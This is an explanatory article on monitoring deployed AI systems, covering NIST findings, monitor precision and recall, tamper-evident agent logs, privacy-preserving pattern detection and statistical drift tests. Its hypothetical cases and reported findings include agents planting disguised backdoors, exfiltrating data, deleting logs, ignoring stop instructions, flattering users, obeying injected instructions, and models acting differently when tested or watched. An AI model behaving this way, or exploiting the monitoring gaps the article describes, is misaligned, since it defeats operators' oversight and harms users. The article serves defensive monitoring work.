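# Monitoring deployed AI systems, detecting anomalies and correcting behaviour after release

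## What it means to monitor an AI system after release

Monitoring an AI system after release means watching what it does while people use it, so that its operator can notice and correct problems in its behaviour. A monitor is any automated or human process that examines a running system's inputs, internal activity, outputs or actions. It can be a filter that searches for forbidden words, a second AI model that reads transcripts, or an employee who reviews fifty conversations every Friday.

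The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. A trial with a few hundred customers would qualify. The report defines monitoring as any kind of measurement from then on, continuous or not, through tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. This covers the system itself and the components it directly works with, but excludes how quickly the public takes up AI and how AI affects the wider economy.

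Engineers monitored ordinary software long before they monitored AI systems. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, the practice of running automated quality checks across the whole life of a program. A version for machine-learning models, MLOps, followed. These practices cover only a small part of what newer systems need. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can return a fluent but seriously harmful answer while every server is running and the logs contain no errors.

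Noticing a fault is of little use unless somebody can act on it. The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, uses "control" to mean the whole loop of monitoring a system and intervening where needed. Online alignment is the part of that loop that corrects the system's behaviour while it stays in service, by changing its instructions, filters, memory or weights (the numbers that training sets) in response to what the operator observes. An external filter can count as part of the system or as one of its controls, so the boundary between them is partly a matter of choice. The choice matters in practice because an operator who checks only what comes out of the filter will not notice that the model behind it has started producing more of what the filter removes.

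### Why tests before release are not enough

Monitoring an AI system after release can use the same tools as evaluating it before release, but under different conditions. Users, rather than evaluators, choose the inputs, there are no reference answers to check outputs against as there usually are in testing, and failures that would have been harmless in testing can hurt people.

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or another model. A hypothetical coding agent reads its customers' code, edits files and runs commands, and it handles 100,000 tasks a week. The same request can lead to different actions on different runs. If one run in 10,000 ends with the agent deleting files outside its task, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a one-in-ten chance of showing this even once (1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095), but after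 release it happens about ten times a week.

More test runs would help with that problem, but not where the test setting differs from real use, which involves odd requests, half-finished projects and unfamiliar tools. Rao and colleagues cite reports of invented facts, flattery of users, security exploits and false claims in deployed models. They also cite evidence that even extensively tested models can perform worse in real use than in tests.

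Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated. The NIST report cautiously concludes that this raises a suspicion that they behave differently in service. That suspicion makes a clean test result weaker evidence, because a pass may show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise when it is being monitored, and Rao and colleagues list deceptive behaviour under observation as a separate barrier.

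Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in its behaviour, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The coding agent's inputs drift if its customers move from one programming language to another. Its behaviour drifts if a model update makes it more likely to skip tests it should run. The relation between inputs and correct outputs drifts if a widely used library changes its interface, so that the same code the agent wrote before now fails. Statistical tests can detect some drift, but only if the operator has kept a baseline to compare with.

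Attackers also adapt, a problem that *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) addresses theoretically. According to NIST, where Vassilev works, his proof extends reasoning used by the mathematician Kurt Gödel to show that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts that adapt to it. NIST therefore argues for continuous monitoring and updating instead of "one and done" security. The proof rules out a guarantee of security, but by itself it does not establish how many attacks will succeed. Updating does not remove this limit, since each new set of guardrails is fixed until the next update, but it shortens the time that a known vulnerability stays open.

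None of this makes evaluation dispensable. A monitor often reports the deleted files after the deletion, and a test could have stopped the release.

### The levels at which one can watch

An operator can watch the coding agent at five levels, from the numbers inside the model up to all of its customers together.

The innermost level is the model's activations, the numerical activity inside the network as it produces text. The agent might deliberately add a back door to a login routine and describe the change as a tidy-up, and a classifier that reads activations might detect a trace of this that the text doesn't reveal. The next level up is a single exchange, one request and its response. For example, a user types the wrong database name and the agent writes the command that erases that database. This is an honest mistake and the activations show nothing odd, but anyone who compares the command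 with the request can see it.

The next level is the trajectory, the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results on one task. An agent might open a file of passwords, then compress a folder, and later upload that folder to an outside address, with each step looking like ordinary work on its own. In a group of agents, one might save a password in a shared notes file and another use it to log in to a server that neither had permission to enter. Read separately, their records show only note-taking and a routine login. At the level of the whole population of users, an agent might recommend the same non-existent software package to hundreds of unconnected customers. This is a small mistake in any one project, but an attacker could exploit the repetition by publishing malicious code under that name.

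The higher levels do not replace the lower ones, because a summary of 100,000 tasks omits the details that would reveal the planted back door. Different parties also have access to different levels. A firm that rents a model through an online service ordinarily has no access to the model's activations, while the developer may know little about the application the firm has built around it. According to Rao and colleagues, developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information, and privacy commitments or trade secrets can stop them from combining it.

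### Unusual, harmful and unwanted

An anomaly is an observation that departs from an expected baseline. Whether it is harmful and whether it goes against what the operator wants are separate questions, though people easily assume either one because the observation is unusual.

If the coding agent suddenly spends a night translating an accounting program out of a language from the 1960s, its behaviour is highly unusual but harmless, because the customer asked for it. Storing users' passwords unencrypted in every project since its release would be harmful but not unusual. The baseline would already include this behaviour, so an anomaly detector wouldn't flag it. An agent that opens a folder its instructions put off limits, reads one file and changes nothing has done no damage but has disobeyed its operator. An operator may also instruct the agent to collect personal data that nobody agreed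 to share, in which case the agent does harm by following instructions.

US government guidance now formally defines one of these cases, the "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines it as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general. A recent executive order tells federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) An incident does not have to be rare or affect outsiders to meet this definition.

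The definition of a control incident does not cover every action the operator didn't want. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the action as instructed by the attacker and do not count it as the primary cause of a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, where the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, where an information system is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's server without anyone's direction. An unauthorised payment by an agent may be a control incident but not a cybersecurity incident.

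The three questions require different evidence. To judge whether something is unusual, a monitor needs a record of normal activity. Whether it is harmful depends on its consequences, which may be discovered weeks later. Whether it is unwanted depends on the operator's instructions to the agent and on what the operator assumed but never wrote down.

### How good a monitor is

Four numbers describe how well a monitor finds bad cases, and one table of counts defines them all. Suppose a monitor checks all 100,000 of the coding agent's weekly tasks, and 100 of them are truly bad by the operator's standard.

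| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad, here 100 of 100,000, or 0.1 per cent. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are bad, here 90 of 1,089, or only about 8 per cent, so whoever reviews the week's alarms will find about eleven false ones for every real one.

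Precision follows from the other three. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision in this formula depends mostly on the base rate. If a developer tries the same monitor on a test set in which half the cases are bad, precision rises to about 99 per cent. A published precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. For half of the alarms in the table to be real, the false positive rate would have to drop from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. A second, more careful check on the flagged tasks can remove many false alarms, although layered checks complicate the arithmetic. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is nearly worthless at base rates as low as the one in the table, because a monitor that never flags anything scores 99.9 per cent.

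Precision is also the easiest of these numbers to measure in service, since staff can review the 1,089 flagged tasks and count how many are bad. Recall depends on the ten bad tasks left unflagged among 98,901 harmless ones. Only about one in ten random samples of 1,000 unflagged tasks would contain a bad one. Rao and colleagues report, from practitioners and the literature, that reliable labels for what a deployed system did right or wrong are often late, expensive or unavailable. Recall figures therefore usually rest on cases planted or labelled beforehand, and they hold for live traffic only to the extent that those cases resemble real ones.

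### What NIST found

To describe what to look for at these levels, Rao and colleagues propose six categories, each with a guiding question and its own reported obstacles.

| Category | Guiding question | An obstacle practitioners or papers report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few reliable reference answers to check against |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Logs scattered across many machines |
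| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on how users and system change each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Little tracking of breaches of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

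Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. When the coding agent erases a database, the problem is one of functionality if the agent made an error and one of security if an attacker planted the command. The operator may not know at first which happened.

The team drafted its categories from 23 papers. It also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked each for a taxonomy, suggesting that about six categories should be enough, which may partly explain why there are six. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium, who proposed their own categories before seeing the draft. (These figures total 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250.) The team expanded the literature to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers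 sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the excerpts from the papers were sorted under the same scheme.

This is a record of what practitioners and researchers say is difficult, much of it reconstructed from notes of unrecorded meetings, and it does not measure how well any monitor performs. The accounts of what people in the field lack are fairly consistent. Participants said they had no trusted standards or guidelines for monitoring methods and no vetted list of tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one said. Another did not know what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. Shared standards are hard to write partly because monitoring depends on the use, and a measure that suits a coding agent may be uninformative for a medical chatbot. Cost and incentives add to the difficulty, since participants saw little reason for customers to pay extra for monitoring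 or for companies to report their own incidents. Human factors also took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

The June 2025 cut-off is old for this field, but later evidence supports the same conclusion. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, still lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, citing the full workshop report, adds that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Varying outputs also make incidents harder to investigate, because an agent run again under similar conditions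 may behave differently, leaving the investigator with only the records kept at the time.

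## Choosing what to watch and keeping the records

An operator has to choose what to record before anything goes wrong. It helps to start from a list of feared failures rather than the data the software already produces. For each failure, the operator asks what signs it would produce, where and how soon they would appear, and who could respond.

A hypothetical online shop has an AI customer-service agent that handles 20,000 conversations a week. The agent can read orders and may refund up to £100 without a person's approval.

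| Feared failure | What would be visible | Where | How soon | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds more than it may | A request above £100, or above the price of the order | Calls to the payment tool | Before the money moves | The payment software, by refusing |
| It promises a refund that it never issued | A promise with no successful payment behind it | Messages compared with tool results | Within minutes | A support worker, by paying or correcting the message |
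| Hidden instructions in an attachment make it pay | Text addressed to the agent, then a refund that the order doesn't justify | Attachments and payment calls | Seconds, if a monitor reads attachments | The fraud team, until the payment settles |
| It refuses refunds that customers are owed | No payment; later complaints and disputed card charges | Complaints and bank notices | Days or weeks | The manager responsible for refund policy |
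| Fraudsters spread small claims over many accounts | Shared cards, addresses or wording | Many accounts' records side by side | Days | The fraud team, by freezing accounts |

The refund above the limit is the easiest of these to deal with, because the rule is exact and the payment software can block the refund before any money moves. The log of blocked refunds is also worth watching, since a sudden run of them suggests that someone has broken the agent's instructions or is testing the limit.

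Wrongful refusals are harder to notice because no payment takes place and many customers give up without complaining, so the shop has to look for them. If the agent refuses 5,000 requests a week and 2 per cent of those refusals are wrong, a random sample of 200 refusals will contain four wrongful ones on average, with a less than 2 per cent chance of containing none (0.98^200 ≈ 0.018). Sampling works much less well for rare failures such as hidden instructions, which a sample of that size would usually miss.

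A warning raised within seconds can still come too late if nobody is there to act on it. If a shop's payments settle overnight and its fraud team works office hours, the team won't see a 2 a.m. warning until after the payments settle. The shop can staff the night shift, or it can hold doubtful payments until nine o'clock and make some honest customers wait.

No such list is complete. The operator can check its list against NIST's six categories to find areas it has left out, and staff who regularly read ordinary conversations will find some failures that nobody anticipated.

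### A record that an investigator can use

Suppose a refund of £480 goes out on an order worth £48, despite the limit. The investigator first needs the exact version of the model and of its standing instructions, because the shop may have edited the instructions that morning, and a provider can replace the model without changing the product's name. The messages may show what the agent was trying to do, and so may the chain of thought, which is the text a reasoning model produces before it answers or acts. Some providers pass on only a summary of that text, and the record should label it as a summary. The tool calls and their results show whether the agent requested £480, or requested £48 and the payment system made the mistake.

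The record also needs to include the agent's permissions at the moment of payment. If an engineer raised the limit to £500 for a test and lowered it an hour later, the payment will look impossible under today's settings. The customer-facing agent may have handed the refund to another agent, so each agent's record should identify the agent that started it (its parent) and any agents it started (its children). The machines' clocks also have to agree. If the payment server's clock runs 90 seconds slow, the log can show a payment before the approval it depended on.

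An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its log can erase entries, whether to hide something or just to free disk space. It is safer if the software that connects the agent to its tools writes the log and sends it to a separate account. The agent has no password for this account, which lets entries be added but not changed or deleted.

The operator can also make tampering detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry and *H* the hash function, the software stores with each entry the fingerprint

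*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so if someone changes entry 50, the stored fingerprints for that entry and all later ones no longer match. An intruder with full control of the storage could recompute the whole chain, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint somewhere else. This method exposes tampering, but it cannot restore deleted entries or reveal events that the software never recorded.

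### Shared formats and agent identifiers

Rao and colleagues describe a quickly growing market of proprietary and open-source monitoring tools. If each tool names the same fields differently, an investigator has to translate between them before joining records from different tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common format. It represents a job as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. Each span records the IDs of the trace, the span itself and the span that started it, so an investigator can rebuild the whole tree of agents and tool calls.

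The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for creating an agent, invoking it, calling a model and executing a tool. They include fields for the agent's identifier, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. By default they leave out the text of prompts and responses, which can be sensitive and very long. A trace of the £480 refund would show that the payment tool ran, but not what the customer had written, unless the shop had turned on text recording. An operator can follow the conventions and still store the trace where the agent can delete it. Through 2025 the project labelled these conventions as under development, so the field names could still change.

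Trace numbers work well inside one company but are less useful when the shop's agent writes to a courier's agent, because the courier can't access the shop's traces. *IDs for AI Systems*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system. Others could use it to look up information such as the system's history of incidents. If the shop's agent sent the courier fifty false claims for lost parcels, the courier could report the identifier and the shop could find the right record.

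Anyone can copy a bare number, so a trustworthy identifier needs a cryptographic signature and someone to maintain a register of valid signers. An identifier that reveals the agent's user also lets every service the agent visits track that person. The shop could avoid this by issuing identifiers that outsiders can trace only to the shop, which would look up the user itself when it receives a serious complaint.

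Most of this infrastructure is still only planned. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) lists ways to identify and authenticate agents among its research priorities. Its companion report makes traceable identity and auditability two of its ten principles for managing agents, and describes work on groups of agents and on supply chains involving several companies as ongoing research.

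### Activity that never reaches the record

Coverage is the share of a system's activity that a monitor checks, and gaps in it can cause even a good detector to miss many bad cases. The share of all bad cases that a monitor catches is its recall on the activity it checks, multiplied by the share of bad cases that occur in that activity. A monitor with 90 per cent recall that checks 80 per cent of activity catches 72 per cent of bad cases if they are evenly spread, but only 45 per cent if half of them occur in the activity it doesn't check. People who know they are breaking the rules have a reason to move to the unmonitored part, so assuming an even spread is usually optimistic.

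Some gaps come from how people set up their tools. A developer may run an agent on a laptop and keep its only log in a local folder. An employee may paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot through a personal account that the employer does not monitor. An agent may start jobs on other machines that continue after its own record ends.

Third-party applications split the evidence further. A company that builds a shopping assistant on a rented model may send all its customers' requests through one account. The model's provider then has the text but may be unable to tell one customer from another.

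Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, leave the largest gap in monitoring. Someone who runs such a model on their own hardware sends nothing to the developer. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can tamper with these models and use them without oversight, and report estimates that they trail the most capable closed models by only 3 to 12 months. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, also from 2024, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that supply computing power or online tools could provide some of the missing information, since many independently run agents still need both. This could also let suppliers watch many law-abiding people, and Chan and colleagues discuss what it would mean for privacy and the concentration of power.

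### Reading patterns instead of conversations

Privacy limits coverage even where the operator could technically record everything. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* cites the copyright suit between the *New York Times* and OpenAI, in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. However, Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues in 电脑商情在线's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Designers can choose what the system retains, for how long, and who can see it.

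Clio, a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models, keeps the overall pattern while sparing staff from reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic describe it in a 2024 paper, also called *Clio*. It works in stages:

1. A language model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out identifying details. A complaint about a late parcel might become "user asks for a refund on a delayed order".
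2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and description for it, again without private details.
4. The system drops clusters that contain too few different accounts or conversations, and a further model check removes descriptions that still reveal something private.
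5. A model sorts the remaining clusters into a hierarchy, which an analyst can browse from broad themes down to narrow ones.

Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Because Anthropic ran this test itself and used artificial data, the result is better evidence that the clustering works than that Clio finds what matters in real traffic. Anthropic also reports that, in real traffic, Clio exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like a violation.

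The minimum cluster size protects individuals, but because of it Clio can miss misuse by one careful person. The summarising model can make mistakes, so Clio's output was not allowed to trigger automatic penalties, according to Anthropic. Clio protects privacy through instructions, thresholds and checks by models, which do not mathematically guarantee that nothing private gets through. Anthropic also said that it ran Clio on some business traffic for safety investigations, restricted the results to authorised staff, and left out certain organisations with zero-retention agreements. Under such an agreement, the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them.

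### Thirty days, or none

Zero retention became a larger problem as models grew more capable, because a provider that discards exchanges can check each one only on its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may indicate an attack.

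Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026 it has required customers of its Mythos and Fable models to let it store prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored text. When an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The data is deleted automatically after 30 days unless a safety flag or a legal duty requires otherwise.

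OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, previewed Private Safety Processing, which is meant to monitor patterns across interactions while keeping zero data retention. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together for repeated probing of safeguards, coordination between accounts, threats disguised as research, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. When they find something, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report them.

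Anthropic had expected to lose business over its data retention rule, and many customers objected. According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. Anthropic announced an alternative on 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and opened it as a public beta on 23 November. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that the data must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can now hold it in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives storage for at least 30 days as the default, despite headlines about a reversal.

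| | Anthropic's default | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| Who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer learns from a flag | The conversation itself, if a reviewer opens it | That an alert exists, with some metadata | Category and severity |

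All three arrangements aim to catch misuse spread over many requests, and they differ mainly in what happens after a flag. Anthropic concedes that human review of flags still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under its default, Anthropic's own staff do this review and can compare cases from many customers. Under the other two, the customer's staff do it. They may know far better whether an odd request was legitimate, but they can see only their own company's cases. If a thief used credentials stolen from three companies, each company would hold a third of the pattern in its stored data, and neither developer's announcement explains how its software would connect the three parts.

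A developer that cannot read the content also has less evidence when it decides whether to block someone. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI has said little about how it will handle false positives. A customer that wants to appeal can show OpenAI the relevant material, but this gives up some of the privacy it signed up for.

Customers may see less than the word "control" suggests. Anthropic's system produces a Safety Case for each suspected problem. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it contains harm categories, the case status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) notes that it includes neither prompts nor responses. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the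 customer's staff also cannot directly read the encrypted safety records in the customer's own storage. A company that keeps no readable logs of its own may therefore learn little from a transcript's identifier. Exame also reports that, on Anthropic's own platform, the safeguards apply to requests through the main programming interface, but not automatically to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

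It is also unclear whether 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argues for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but does not defend the 30-day figure. Anthropic had not disclosed what period its automated analysis covers, so outsiders cannot work out how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape it. Anthropic also let eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention from September until the new system was ready. Its real-time filters still ran on that traffic, but the company itself argues that such filters miss the most sophisticated misuse.

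Almost everything known about how well these systems work comes from the companies that sell them. Abdullahi reports that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested Anthropic's system privately, but customers' trials are not an independent audit. Neither company's announcement includes a recall or false positive rate, so a buyer cannot tell how much detection is lost when the developer's staff stop reading flagged cases.

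OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check the central claim that the system traces patterns across interactions without anyone at the company reading them. The Russian technology site ixbt reported on 28 November, in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), that the rollout had begun in September, but its report doesn't mention a white paper.

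By then OpenAI was testing another component, Private Inference, with a few customers. It relies on confidential computing, in which the hardware isolates a program so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read its data. The hardware can also issue a signed statement of which program it is running (remote attestation), which customers could check instead of relying on a promise. They would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse-monitoring system, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out. As of 26 November OpenAI had not disclosed how its version works, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* on the Chinese news site IT之家.

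In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties of such designs. Updates are difficult because a monitor has to change as attackers adapt, and each change produces a program the customer has not yet verified.

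## Detecting drift and unusual traffic statistically

An operator with a few weeks of records can compare current traffic with earlier traffic. Statistical tests can do this for millions of exchanges with little computation and without anyone reading the exchanges. The tests show only that some measurement has changed, and how the operator should respond depends on the cause.

### Inputs, right answers and the system itself

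Drift can start in the inputs, in the correct answers or in the system itself. Input drift affects the online shop's customer-service agent every December, when more customers ask about gift receipts. Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same input. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a customer asking about a kettle bought 45 days ago should get a different answer. The system itself changes when a provider replaces the model, or when engineers move the same model to servers that do arithmetic slightly differently.

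Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that older work on concept drift mostly dealt with inputs and labels, while a deployed language model can also change through its document search, tools, user feedback or refusal policy. An agent's memory can drift too, as its notes accumulate. Even deliberate changes can go wrong, as when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

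The operator can detect input drift from the inputs alone, but detecting concept drift requires correct answers, which often arrive late or never. To detect changes in the system, the operator can send the same prompts every day and compare the replies. Any difference beyond ordinary random variation must come from the system, although this test may miss changes on servers that handle customers' requests but not the test prompts.

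### Comparing two batches of traffic

A two-sample test takes a batch of old data and a batch of new data, and asks how surprising the difference between them would be if both came from the same source. For a single number, such as message length, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every length *t*, it compares the share of old messages no longer than *t* with the share of new ones, and it reports the largest gap:

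*D* = max over *t* of |*F*_old(*t*) − *F*_new(*t*)|.

Suppose 60 per cent of last month's messages to the shop had fewer than 50 words, compared with 45 per cent of this week's. *D* is then at least 0.15. With 10,000 messages in each batch, chance alone produces a *D* above about 0.019 only 5 per cent of the time, so message lengths have clearly changed.

With batches this large, a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant even if it has no practical importance. Yet a change confined to a small share of messages can move *D* by at most that share. If a new fraud ring writes one message in a thousand, *D* rises by at most 0.001, and the shop would need about 3.7 million messages in each batch for a gap of that size to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The test also compares only one variable at a time. If two equally large groups of customers, one terse and one wordy,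 swap habits, the overall distribution of message lengths stays the same and the test misses the change.

Text has no single natural number to compare. Operators therefore often convert each message into an embedding, the kind of list of numbers that Clio uses to group similar summaries, and compare the two clouds of points. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a function *s* that scores how similar two embeddings are. If *a* and *a*′ are random old messages and *b* and *b*′ random new ones,

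MMD² = average *s*(*a*, *a*′) + average *s*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *s*(*a*, *b*).

If the old messages have an average similarity of 0.62 to each other, the new ones 0.66, and old to new only 0.55, then MMD² is 0.62 + 0.66 − 1.10 = 0.18. If both batches came from the same source, MMD² would be close to zero. To judge how surprising 0.18 is, the software pools all the messages, splits them at random a thousand times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

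MMD can find changes in combinations of features that separate tests on each feature miss, but it is even less sensitive than *D* to small groups of messages. If 1 per cent of messages are of a new kind, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all of them were. MMD also depends on the embedding, and one that mainly captures topic may put an honest refund request and a forged one in almost the same place.

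### Scoring a single message

Out-of-distribution scores help the agent judge whether the current message is unlike anything the shop has tested, which batch tests cannot do. A simple score is the distance from the message's embedding to its nearest neighbours in a reference set of ordinary messages. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the embedding lies from the average of the reference set, giving more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary messages vary little.

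The operator can turn any such score into a rank. Suppose 4 of 999 reference messages are at least as far from their neighbours as the new one. Counting the new message itself, 5 of 1,000 are at least this unusual, which gives a p-value of 0.005.

If the shop flags every conversation with a p-value of 0.01 or less, it will flag about 200 of its 20,000 weekly conversations even when nothing has changed. These may include a customer writing in Welsh and another who pasted in an entire warranty, but probably not a thief who uses a stolen account to ask politely for an ordinary refund. The score is more useful for deciding when the agent should hand an unfamiliar conversation to a person than for finding people who mean harm, because those people can copy how other customers write.

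### Why an hourly test needs different mathematics

A test's 5 per cent false alarm rate applies to a single use. If the operator runs the test on fresh data every hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 per cent. Farran (2026) states in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone repeats it forever, even on a perfectly stable model.

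A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but makes the test slow to notice small, lasting changes, because it judges each hour separately and forgets the hours before. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting factory output, adds up the evidence instead. If *z*ₜ is the number of standard deviations by which hour *t* lies above the baseline, the chart keeps a running total

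*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*),

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* drains the total in ordinary hours, and the zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would hide a later rise.

A hypothetical chatbot normally refuses 2 per cent of requests, and its operator samples 10,000 replies an hour. The hourly refusal rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or about 0.14 percentage points. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, six hours with slightly high refusal rates could go as follows.

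| Hour | Refusal rate | *z* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.14% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.35% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.07% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2.28% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 2.14% | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single hour was more than three standard deviations from the baseline, so a rule that flags only such hours would never have raised an alert.

The formula above detects only a rise. With these settings, it gives a false alarm about once every 931 hours on average, according to tables published by the software company SAS. An operator who also wants to detect a fall, which could mean the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests, adds a mirror-image chart. Together, the two charts give a false alarm about once every 465 hours, or 19 days.

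| True refusal rate | Shift in standard deviations | Average hours until the pair raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% | 0 | 465 (a false alarm) |
| 2.07% | 0.5 | 38 |
| 2.14% | 1 | 10.4 |
| 2.28% | 2 | 4.0 |

The three-standard-deviation rule has a similar false alarm rate, about one in 370 hours, but takes 44 hours on average to detect the shift to 2.14 per cent.

One false alarm every 19 days may be tolerable, but the total grows with the number of charts. One chart for each combination of ten languages, five products and four regions makes 200. If the charts are independent and each averages one false alarm every 465 hours, together they produce 200 × 24 / 465, or about ten a day. Raising *h* to 6 cuts this to just under four a day and adds two hours to the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift. To limit false alarms to one a week across all 200 charts, the operator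 would need an *h* of about 9.3 and wait about 19 hours to detect that shift.

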